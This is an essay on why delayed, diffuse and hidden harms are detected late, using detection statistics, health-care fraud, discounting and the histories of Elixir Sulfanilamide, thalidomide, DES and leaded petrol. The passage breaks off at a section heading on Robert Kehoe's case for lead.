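# Why societies underweight delayed and invisible harms: drugs, pollution and AI

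## What makes a harm delayed or invisible

Delayed and invisible harms are injuries, illnesses and losses that people struggle to connect with their cause. Some appear years after the exposure. Others look like misfortunes that happen anyway, and can be detected only by counting cases across thousands of people. Leaded petrol, the pregnancy drug DES and fine particles in city air all caused such harm for decades before governments acted, and researchers now argue over whether AI systems could do something similar. Research in medicine, economics, psychology and law examines why societies respond late to such harms, and why they sometimes respond too strongly to dangers that turn out to be small.

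A harm can escape notice because it comes long after the exposure that caused it. When this delay, called latency, lasts years, the victim has meanwhile encountered many other possible causes, and many more people have had the same exposure before anyone falls ill. A harm that accumulates slowly can also go unnoticed. *Blindsided by Change* (Olson and Rejeski, 2017) cites an estimate that the world has lost half its topsoil in 150 years. That is less than half a percent a year, too little for a farmer to notice from one harvest to the next.

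A harm can also be hidden by the background rate, which is how often an illness or event occurs without the exposure. A National Academies publication on drug safety gives the example of 30 reports of stroke among the users of a drug. Whether 30 is too many depends on how common strokes are and how many people take the drug. If 1 in 1,000 similar people has a stroke each year without the drug, 30 strokes a year would be expected among 30,000 users even if the drug caused none. Among 3,000 users, 30 would be ten times the expected number. The problem is worse when the side effect resembles the disease under treatment. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, mention that drugs for disturbed heart rhythm can also cause it.

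Some harms are diffuse, with many people each bearing a small share of the damage or a small added risk. A firm that overcharges a million customers by one pound each has taken a million pounds, but no customer has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. Other harms are invisible because someone hides them.

One harm can have several of these features at once, but it helps to distinguish them because they call for different remedies. Longer follow-up deals with latency but does little about a high background rate, which researchers need a comparison group to address. Neither method is much use against competent fraud.

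### A worked example

Suppose a million people take a product. In scenario A, it causes 100 cases a year of a disease that hardly anyone otherwise gets. In scenario B, it raises the number of heart attacks among them from 10,000 to 11,000 a year. If one case of the disease is as bad as one heart attack, B does ten times the damage.

| | Case A: rare disease | Case B: heart attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
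| Cases a year without the product | almost none | 10,000 |
| Cases a year with the product | 100 | 11,000 |
| Expected among one doctor's 100 patients, without and with | about 0 and 0.01 | 1.0 and 1.1 |
| Expected in a group of 3,000, without and with | about 0 and 0.3 | 30 and 33 |

If the million users are divided among 10,000 doctors, about 100 doctors in case A see a patient with the disease. Most of them will remember it, since they have probably never seen another. If a few write to a medical journal, readers can start to look for what the patients had in common. Doctors and lawyers call an illness a signature disease when it is so rare without a given exposure that a few cases point to the cause. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, uses the term more strictly, for diseases that do not occur at all without the exposure, as quoted in Schachtman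 Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026). A disease does not have to meet that stricter definition for its cause to be detected. Researchers needed only eight patients and a small comparison group to tie DES to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, as Stricker and Psaty recount.

In case B, a doctor with 100 patients on the product expects 1.1 heart attacks a year instead of 1.0. The chance of seeing none that year is about 33%, against 37% without the product. Even an attentive doctor could not notice that difference. The patients can't notice it either, because a heart attack is a familiar illness that each of them can explain by other causes, such as age or smoking. The painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks, was a real case of this type.

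Even when we know how many people a product has harmed, we may not be able to identify them. The product caused 1,000 of the 11,000 heart attacks in case B, but nobody can say which 1,000. The people who had them are statistical victims, known only as an excess over the background rate. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) describes epidemiology as measuring whether an agent can cause a disease and how much extra disease it produces in a group. For any one heart attack patient in case B, the chance that the product was responsible is 1 in 11, or about 9%. That chance would exceed one half only if the product more than doubled the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) notes that some judges have used a doubling of risk as the test of "more likely than not", under which all 1,000 victims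 in case B would lose.

A controlled trial can easily miss a small increase in risk. Suppose researchers give 3,000 people a product that raises the expected number of heart attacks among them from 30 to 33, and give another 3,000 people a dummy pill. Even if both groups took identical pills, their totals would differ by eight or more heart attacks about a third of the time, so a gap of three is almost no evidence of harm. For an 80% chance of detecting the real effect at the usual standard of significance, the researchers would need roughly 160,000 people in each group, and few sponsors would pay for that. Large databases of patient records can help, though *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* warns that studies of very large populations are also often too weak to detect important side effects.

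The trial would usually miss the rare disease too. At 1 case per 10,000 users, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people on the product gets it. A count of zero only limits how high the true rate is likely to be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate. This is called the rule of three. For 3,000 people, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate in case A and would mean 1,000 cases among a million users.

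*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and gave it for groups of more than 30. The rule applies only when researchers have seen no cases of a harm, so it doesn't help with heart attacks, which occur in any large group. It also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a case. Reviewers who follow *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule gives 3/*n* as an upper limit on the risk, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such upper limits in later decisions for the sake of caution can backfire, and that it is better to use everything already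 known about the risk.

Real trials are often smaller than the one in the example. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. For ordinary medicines, a median of 1,787 people had received at least one dose before approval. By the rule of three, a harm that never appears in a group of that size could still affect 1 user in 600. For medicines against rare diseases, the median was 333 people, so a harm that never appeared could still affect about 1 in 110.

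The gap is wider for delayed effects. The international guideline for medicines intended for long-term use, in place since 1995, sets a minimum of 1,000 people in total but only 100 who have taken the medicine for a year. If a side effect appears only after twelve months of use, a company could meet the guideline, see no cases among its 100 long-term patients, and still be selling a medicine that harms up to 3% of long-term users. If the side effect takes five years to appear, the one-year data contain no information about it. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the guideline gives no calculation or reason for its thresholds.

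### Harms that someone hides

Researchers can find an accidental harm if they study enough people for long enough, but someone who causes harm deliberately can watch how the search works and adapt. Malcolm Sparrow's *Invisible harms* (2010) is about problems that the authorities see only a small part of. Sparrow, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School who has advised on fraud control, gives several reasons why the rest stays hidden. Fraudsters study detection systems and design schemes to evade them. Victims of domestic violence or blackmail are often unable or afraid to report it. In bribery and drug dealing, everyone involved takes part by choice, so nobody complains.

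His main example is American health insurance. In *Fraud in the U.S. Health-Care System* (2008), he explains that computers pay most claims without human scrutiny, checking whether the bill is in order but not whether the patient received the treatment. Someone who correctly bills for an invented treatment therefore gets paid. The authorities set their fraud-control budget according to the number of cases detected. When they spend little, they find few cases, and everyone assumes the budget is large enough.

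A rise in cases would not settle the matter either, since it could mean better detection or more fraud, and a fall would also be ambiguous. Between 1996 and 2000, the share of payments that auditors found to be improper in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, fell from 14% to 6.8%. The Clinton administration claimed to have halved the problem, but the auditors had mostly worked from records that doctors and clinics mailed to them, and had assumed the records were true. Sparrow offers two other explanations for the decline: automation had reduced clerical errors, and fraudsters had learned to send a forged medical record to match the forged bill.

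Sparrow's remedy is to draw a random sample of claims and investigate each one thoroughly enough to expose a lie, for instance by contacting the patient. This would give an estimate of the whole problem that does not depend on where the authorities had looked before. In *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*, Sparrow (2009) told a Senate subcommittee that without such an estimate, people guess high or low according to their interests. His own figure, hundreds of billions of dollars a year in losses, was also a guess, and he conceded that nobody knew the first digit. Sasha Abramsky's interview with him, *Stop the Bleeding*, contains somewhat better evidence. In it, Sparrow says that a single prosecution was sometimes followed by a drop of more than 90% in all billing for the procedure concerned. Some honest clinics may also have billed less out of fear, but it is hard to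 see how most of the bills that disappeared could have been genuine.

Law enforcement that waits for complaints also misses harms outside medicine when the victims don't notice them. Yunsieg Kim's *Incognito Consumer Harm* discusses products such as a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly films inside people's homes. The owners don't know they are being filmed, so they neither complain to the regulator nor sue. Kim concludes that discovering such harms depends largely on leaks, hacks and whistleblowers. Sparrow likewise credits whistleblowers, mostly employees, with exposing most of the big corporate health frauds.

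### How much attention a harm deserves

Judging whether a society neglects these harms requires a standard for how much attention they deserve. A reasonable standard starts from expected size, which is the damage if the harm is real multiplied by the probability that it is. Suppose a regulator sees a 10% chance that the extra 1,000 heart attacks in case B are real. The expected damage is 100 heart attacks a year, the same as the 100 certain cases in case A, so the two harms deserve about the same effort if they are equally easy to prevent. Underweighting means giving a harm less attention or effort than its expected size warrants, after reasonable allowance for uncertainty and time. A regulator who gave the possible heart attacks a tenth of the effort that a proven harm of that size deserves would not be underweighting them, but one who ignored them until the proof was complete would be.

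Some doubt is reasonable because early warnings are often wrong. Stricker and Psaty cite a check on 47 suspected drug reactions that doctors had described in four leading medical journals in 1963. Later evidence clearly confirmed 35 of them. That is a good record, but a regulator who withdrew a drug after every such report would have acted on a doubtful one about a quarter of the time. Regulators can make two errors: a false alarm, when they restrict something harmless, and a missed harm, when they allow something harmful. Given the same evidence, they can reduce missed harms only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. A missed harm therefore does not by itself prove underweighting, which depends on what people knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they made the decision.

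Discounting means counting a future cost or benefit as less than the same one today. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm of size *H* that occurs *t* years from now counts as *H*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ. At 3% a year, 1,000 deaths in 50 years count as about 228 deaths today, and at 7% they count as about 34. An official who switches from 3% to 7% therefore cuts the weight of those deaths by 85%, even if the evidence about the hazard hasn't changed.

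There are decent arguments for some discounting. Money that a government doesn't spend on prevention now can earn a return and buy more protection later, and doctors may have a cure in 50 years. The harm may also never arrive, although anyone who has already lowered its probability for that reason should not discount for it again. But a death in 2076 is no less bad for the person who dies, and many philosophers reject giving it less weight merely because it comes later. Olson and Rejeski list social discounting among the biases that distort people's view of slow threats, which seems too strong as a general verdict. A steady rate that officials state openly is a choice that others can examine and dispute. It differs from the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists have measured, in which people discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future.

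### The seen and the unseen

In his July 1850 essay *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat wrote that an action or a law has a series of effects, and that only the first appears together with its cause. A bad economist considers only that first effect, he argued, while a good one also considers the later effects, which have to be foreseen. In his best-known example, a boy breaks a window and onlookers console the owner by saying that at least the glazier has work. They see the six francs the glazier earns, but not the shoes the owner would otherwise have bought or the sale the shoemaker has lost. If the window had not been broken, the owner would have had both the window and the shoes.

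The shoemaker does not know that he has lost anything. In *Faceless harms*, Mark Wood describes losses of this kind in individual lives, such as the opportunities that never reach a person whose reputation has suffered online. Bastiat was criticizing tariffs and public spending. He asserted, with more confidence than his examples justify, that when the first consequence of an act is pleasant, the later ones are almost always disastrous, and he gave no count of cases to support this. People on any side of an argument can also point to unseen costs that suit them, so the idea is useful mainly as a reason to measure those costs.

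Harms caused by caution can be as invisible as those caused by carelessness. Suppose the product in case B also prevents 3,000 strokes a year, and a regulator bans it because of the 1,000 heart attacks. The ban then causes 3,000 strokes a year. Those patients are statistical victims too, because their illness is common and they have no way of knowing that the banned product would have prevented it.

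## Untested drugs, 1906 to 1971

In the early twentieth century, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 mainly regulated labels. According to *Part I* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s official history, a label could not be false or misleading, and it had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the Act the next year, but officials then had to prove that the seller meant to defraud. By the 1930s the FDA was exhibiting dangerous products that were still legal, such as Radithor, a tonic containing radium. Even so, *Part II* recounts that a bill to replace the Act spent five years in Congress.

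Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and tightened the rules in 1962 because of thalidomide. Doctors had traced the elixir deaths to the drug within weeks and the thalidomide injuries after four years. DES, a hormone that millions of pregnant women took, stayed in use under both laws, and no one showed until 1971 that it caused cancer in some of their daughters.

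### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee came to sell it as a liquid. In June 1937, a salesman reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form. The chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell before 633 shipments went out. Nobody had tested it on animals, although medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

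The body turns diethylene glycol into an acid that kills cells in the kidney's tubules. The cells swell and block the tubules, so urine stops flowing and waste builds up in the blood. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* describes the same process in The Gambia, where contaminated syrups poisoned children in 2022. The American victims of 1937, many of them children with sore throats, were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks, and doctors had no antidote. Akst reports in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* that 71 adults and 34 children died.

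The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October. The injury was about as easy to trace to a drug as any could be, because people with sore throats do not normally die of kidney failure and these patients had all just taken the same unfamiliar product. Doctors could also compare the liquid with the tablets, which contained the same drug and had not killed anyone in this way. One doctor who had prescribed sulfanilamide for years lost six patients to the new liquid.

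Some of the people involved nevertheless tried to hide it. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector he had given the elixir to five patients and none had died. The inspector asked around town and learned that four had. He found the bottle at the grave of one of them, where the family had left it by custom. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons had killed 105 people, and at the same rate the full 240 would have killed more than 4,000.

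The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so the label was false. Ballentine notes that Massengill would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution".

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 shifted the burden of proof from the government to the manufacturer, which had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) describes how the FDA, which had mostly confiscated bad drugs, now had to evaluate new ones. The Act did not say which tests a company had to do, and it did not require evidence that a drug worked. Its default was also weak, because a company could start selling if the FDA did nothing for 60 days.

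The new law would have stopped the elixir, since a few simple animal tests would have shown it was poisonous. Thalidomide's danger was harder to detect because the drug looked unusually safe in standard animal tests.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* recounts that the drug had made animals sleepy in the company's tests, and that even high doses had killed few of them. This made it attractive, because the usual sedatives at the time, barbiturates, were deadly in overdose. The company assumed the results applied to people, and its leaflets recommended the drug to pregnant women, many of whom used it for morning sickness. Thalidomide was sold in 46 countries.

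More of the same testing might not have helped. *New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos* states that nobody had seen birth defects in mice or rats before the launch, and that researchers found them in rabbits and chicks only later. Even a careful company that tested the drug on pregnant rats could have been falsely reassured.

The earliest known victim of thalidomide was born before the drug went on sale. A Grünenthal employee had given samples to his pregnant wife, and on Christmas Day 1956 she had a daughter without ears, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. One such birth proves little, because some babies have malformations whatever their mothers take. But thousands more followed, and although the harm was visible at birth, only months after the mother took the drug, nobody announced the connection until late 1961. *The Duogynon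 controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* points to the country's lack of an effective drug law, scarce information about side effects and poor communication between scientists and doctors. A doctor who delivered one malformed baby had no easy way to learn that colleagues elsewhere had delivered others.

Two doctors independently linked thalidomide to birth defects. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, started with the malformed babies and asked their mothers what they had taken. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, started with the drug, and wrote to *The Lancet* in December 1961 that almost 20% of the babies born to women who had taken it had multiple severe abnormalities. Usually, about 1.5% of babies had any abnormality.

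Both were helped by how unusual the injury was. Many of the children had phocomelia, a condition most doctors never see, in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* reports differences in the arms or hands of up to 87% of survivors. Thalidomide also damaged hearts and kidneys, and it killed many babies in the womb. Miscarriages and heart defects are common enough that neither the mother nor her doctor would have suspected a sleeping pill, and no one knows how many pregnancies the drug ended. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations, about 5,000 of them in West Germany.

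In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that the agency had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs. Kelsey asked Merrell for better evidence. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company had sent too few reports, most of them testimonials from doctors rather than sound studies. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that her husband, also a pharmacologist, picked out the claim that the drug had no lethal dose and remarked that no one could say this of any other substance. Kelsey thought Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, though she did not particularly think it was dangerous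 at this stage. She rejected a second set of studies as well.

Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage in their hands and feet after taking the drug for months. She wondered what a drug that could harm adult nerves might do to a foetus, and asked Merrell for more information.

Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide on poor evidence, and she held out long enough for evidence that it caused birth defects to arrive from other countries. She is sometimes wrongly remembered as having discovered the link herself. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* puts the number of American births tied to the drug at 17, although Merrell had already given it to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge. West Germany, with less than a third of the American population, had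 about 5,000 affected children. If Americans had taken thalidomide as freely as West Germans did, the United States would probably have had more than 10,000 victims.

Congress responded with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. A company now needed the FDA's approval before it could sell a new drug. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had not responded. The company also had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. After approval, it had to keep records of patients' experience with the drug and report them, an early form of post-market surveillance, the search for a product's harms after it goes on sale. Researchers had to obtain consent from the people they tested drugs on, except where they judged this not feasible or against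 the patient's interests. The FDA also had to check whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked.

The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was a good sedative. It was in the law because Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings in 1959 by complaining that patients paid too much for drugs whose makers exaggerated their benefits. Critics later argued that the requirement delayed useful drugs. But it was a suitable test for DES, because by 1962 researchers had known for nine years that DES did not do what doctors prescribed it for.

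### DES and the 1953 trial

DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, first made in 1938. It was cheap, potent and unpatented, and it could be taken by mouth. The FDA approved it in 1941 for conditions such as menopausal symptoms, and in 1947 for preventing miscarriage (UChicago Medicine, *The DES saga*, 2018). Advertisements in medical journals soon recommended it for all pregnancies. About 2 to 4 million American women took it while pregnant.

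The idea of giving diethylstilbestrol (DES) to pregnant women came from George and Olive Smith, Harvard researchers who believed that many pregnancies failed for lack of hormones. They reported fewer miscarriages and premature births among women who took the drug. *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk* points out, however, that they had not chosen their comparison group at random and knew which women were taking DES. A doctor who believes in a treatment may give it to the more promising patients or take better care of them. Herbst (2015) adds in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* that the laboratory tests behind the theory later turned out not to measure the intended hormone.

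William Dieckmann and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested the claim properly by giving DES to 840 pregnant women, on a schedule the Smiths had suggested, and identical dummy tablets to 806 others (Dieckmann, Davis and colleagues, 1953, *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*). Neither the women nor their doctors knew who was getting DES. The drug did not reduce miscarriages, premature births, deaths of babies around the time of birth, or toxaemia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. When Dieckmann presented the results, a doctor from St. Louis said that his own study, with 350 pregnancies completed so far, had produced virtually identical results.

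The Smiths reasonably objected that DES might help only women like their Boston patients, many of whom had suffered bleeding or earlier miscarriages. The Chicago women were ordinary patients, most of them healthy. Dieckmann's team had anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis after adjusting their groups to resemble the Smiths', but DES still made no difference. George Smith conceded at the meeting that he wished they had given their own comparison group a placebo, but the Smiths remained convinced that DES had saved many babies.

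Doctors kept prescribing DES partly because they had seen it appear to work. Testing Treatments gives the example of a British obstetrician whose patient had had two stillbirths. He gave her DES in her third pregnancy and the baby lived. In her fourth he withheld it, thinking that her body might now manage without help, and the baby died in the womb. But many women who have lost pregnancies go on to have a healthy baby without any treatment, so a doctor who gives all of them DES will credit the drug with every success. DES also seemed harmless because the babies looked normal at birth, so doctors didn't need much evidence of benefit to prescribe it.

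The law gave them little reason to stop, because the 1938 Act required proof that a drug was safe but not that it worked. When the National Academy of Sciences rated older drugs in the 1960s, it still called DES "possibly effective" for preventing miscarriage.

The number of women who took DES after 1953 is uncertain. Herbst mentions a belief that use stayed heavy through the 1960s, while *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011) states that it declined after Dieckmann's trial and three others found no benefit. Heinonen's *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* (1972) supports a decline, though use continued. From sales research, he estimated that most likely 10,000 to 16,000, and at most 50,000, of the girls born in the United States each year from 1960 to 1970 had been exposed. The likelier figure is under 1% of girls, but over the eleven years it adds up to between 110,000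 and 176,000 whose mothers took DES after the best available trial had found no benefit.

In 1978 *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol*, a paper in *The Lancet*, reanalysed the trial's figures and concluded that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. Cochrane's *Oestrogen supplementation, mainly diethylstilbestrol, for preventing miscarriages and other adverse pregnancy outcomes*, a later review of all the trials, also found increases in miscarriage and premature birth. Dieckmann's team had designed the study to learn whether DES helped, and once they saw that it didn't, they reported no effect. So for 25 years doctors had access to published evidence that DES was causing the miscarriages it was meant to prevent. No individual doctor could have noticed, because these were the misfortunes that the patients already feared.

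### The cluster in Boston

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw seven young women with vaginal cancer, most of them with clear-cell adenocarcinoma. The hospital had never before recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. While the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues were looking for an explanation, one patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant with her daughter, and wondered whether it mattered.

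Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer then carried out a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* describes the method. The cases were the seven patients and one more from another hospital, aged 15 to 22. The researchers matched each case with four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of her, for a total of 32 controls. They interviewed the mothers of both groups about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding, earlier miscarriages and breastfeeding.

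Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 control mothers, four for each patient, had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the one exposed mother in a group of five would be the patient's mother one time in five. The chance of that happening in all seven groups with an exposed mother is (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

That number somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because Herbst had already heard about DES from some of the same mothers before he designed the study. Doctors gave DES to women with bleeding or previous miscarriages, so whatever caused those problems might also have caused the cancer. But some control mothers had had the same problems without taking DES, and their daughters were healthy. Herbst and his co-authors still asked for more data, while advising doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. Five more cases soon turned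 up in the New York State cancer registry, all in patients aged 15 to 19 at diagnosis, according to Science for the People's *Stilbestrol*, and by 1972 Herbst's own registry had 91. The paper came out in April 1971, and in November the FDA warned doctors against using DES in pregnancy. Doctors in Europe continued to use it for some years.

Later work showed that the cancer was rare even among exposed daughters. Herbst estimates a risk of about 1 in 1,000, with an average age at diagnosis of 19. *Clear Cell Adenocarcinoma of Uterine Cervix* cites 1.6 in 1,000 by the age of 39. A trial would not have been enough to detect a cancer this rare. The 840 women who took DES in Chicago would have had roughly 400 daughters. Even if Dieckmann had followed every one of them for twenty years, he would have had about a 67% chance of seeing no case at Herbst's estimated rate.

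Women exposed to DES before birth may still be at risk. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born in the DES years, 1947 to 1971, with women born earlier. The younger group had about 3.4 times the expected number of cases at ages 40 to 44, and about 1.8 times at 60 to 64. The estimates are very uncertain. For the women in their early forties, the plausible range runs from slightly below the expected number to more than 28 times it, even though the registries covered over 90% of the US population. The researchers knew when the women were born but not whose mothers had taken DES, which probably hides part of the effect.

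### If the cancer had been a common one

| | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide | DES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latency | Days to weeks | Months, from early pregnancy to birth | About 19 years on average, sometimes over 40 |
| Rarity of the injury | Fatal kidney failure, very rare in people with minor infections | Missing or shortened limbs, very rare | Clear-cell cancer of the vagina, almost unknown in young women |
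| From first use to action | About six weeks (1937) | Four years (1957 to 1961) | 24 years from approval for miscarriage (1947 to 1971) |

All three injuries were rare enough to act as signature diseases, in the looser sense of the term. The timing differed mostly because of latency, though thalidomide took longer than its latency required because nobody was bringing the cases together. With DES, doctors moved fast once cases appeared. The study was published about five years after the first patient, and the FDA acted seven months later.

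The link would almost certainly have taken much longer to find if DES had caused a common cancer instead. About 1 in 8 American women develop breast cancer in their lifetime. If DES had given breast cancer to the same 1 in 1,000 daughters, 1,000 exposed daughters would have had 126 cases instead of 125, most of them in middle age or later. No doctor would have found eight such patients remarkable or thought to ask their mothers what they took while pregnant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have had to follow about 1.7 million exposed women, and as many unexposed ones, for life. Since 2 to 4 million pregnant women took DES, the country had only about 1 to 2 million exposed daughters.

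A larger effect would have been detectable in principle, but someone would have needed a reason to look. Research on DES and breast cancer in the mothers themselves illustrates how slow detection can be. *Mortality in women given diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy* analysed deaths among 7,675 women who had received the drug. Deaths from breast cancer were 27% more frequent with DES, but the plausible range ran from 4% fewer to 69% more. After the researchers allowed for other differences between the women, the increase was 38%, with a range from 3% to 85%, which only just excluded no effect half a century after the prescriptions.

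Doctors might have discovered that DES was harmful even without the rare cancer. Many of the daughters had unusual vaginal tissue or an abnormally shaped womb, and some had trouble conceiving or gave birth too early, so a gynaecologist could eventually have noticed a pattern. But most of what researchers know about these more common harms, including a higher risk of breast cancer in daughters over 40, comes from groups of exposed families that they began to follow after doctors had linked the rare cancer to DES. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* describes one such group, 693 mothers from Dieckmann's trial. Their records had existed since the early 1950s, but researchers did not publish the first comparison of their breast cancer rates until 1978.

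## Leaded petrol and city smog, 1921 to 2021

American drug law did not apply to car exhaust. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) quotes the Surgeon General telling a 1925 conference on leaded petrol that no federal law let him act against such a substance, even if it proved harmful. The additive, tetraethyl lead, had poisoned factory workers quickly, and newspapers had reported their deaths. Everyone else took in small amounts of lead from air, food and dust for years, and no one could see the effect in any individual. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

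### Deaths in the factories

On 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, poured tetraethyl lead into a test engine, and it immediately ran more quietly and powerfully, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021). The additive stopped "knock", a fault that had limited engine power. It went on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that left out the word lead.

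Doctors already knew that lead was an industrial poison. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The official whose division could have tested this objected that a study might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, but relying on ordinary use is reasonable only if a poison acts quickly.

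General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes. By August 1924 the contract gave the new Ethyl Corporation the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" even in their own letters, in case a newspaper got hold of them.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines announced that its tests had found no danger to the public. The *New York Times* later uncovered more than 300 poisonings at a DuPont plant, which workers called "the House of the Butterflies" because the victims snatched at insects that weren't there. Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery of the lead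 additive, had taken a long holiday in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. The following year, he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

The deaths forced a public debate, but they also made it easy to confuse two hazards. The workers had absorbed concentrated tetraethyl lead, which attacks the brain within days. The public would mostly absorb far smaller doses of the lead compounds left after engines burned it. Ethyl promised to make its factories safer, but that did not settle whether leaded exhaust was safe for the public.

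### The 1925 conference

The conference met in Washington on 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, asked how anyone could control conditions across a whole country the way they might in a factory.

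Most of the public health officials wanted proof of harm before they would support a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that if leaded petrol were dangerous, 27 months of sales would already have produced some poisonings. He was also a consultant to Ethyl, though probably few delegates knew it. His argument works only for illness that appears within 27 months and that a doctor would recognise as lead poisoning.

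The Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts, which examined 252 men and reported after seven months. Of these men, 134 drove or serviced cars that ran on leaded petrol, 57 did the same work with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. Even if none of the 134 had shown any sign of illness, the study could not have ruled out a risk of up to 1 in 45, by the rule of three. The drivers had used the fuel for only about two years, so the study could not show the effects of exposure over decades. It also included no children.

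The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer use might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and urged Congress to pay for further research. That was defensible as an interim judgement. But the government never funded the research, and accepted a proposal from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's own medical adviser, that the industry should pay for it. Sales resumed in 1926. From 1930 to 1976, 90% of American petrol contained lead, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005).

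### Kehoe's case for lead

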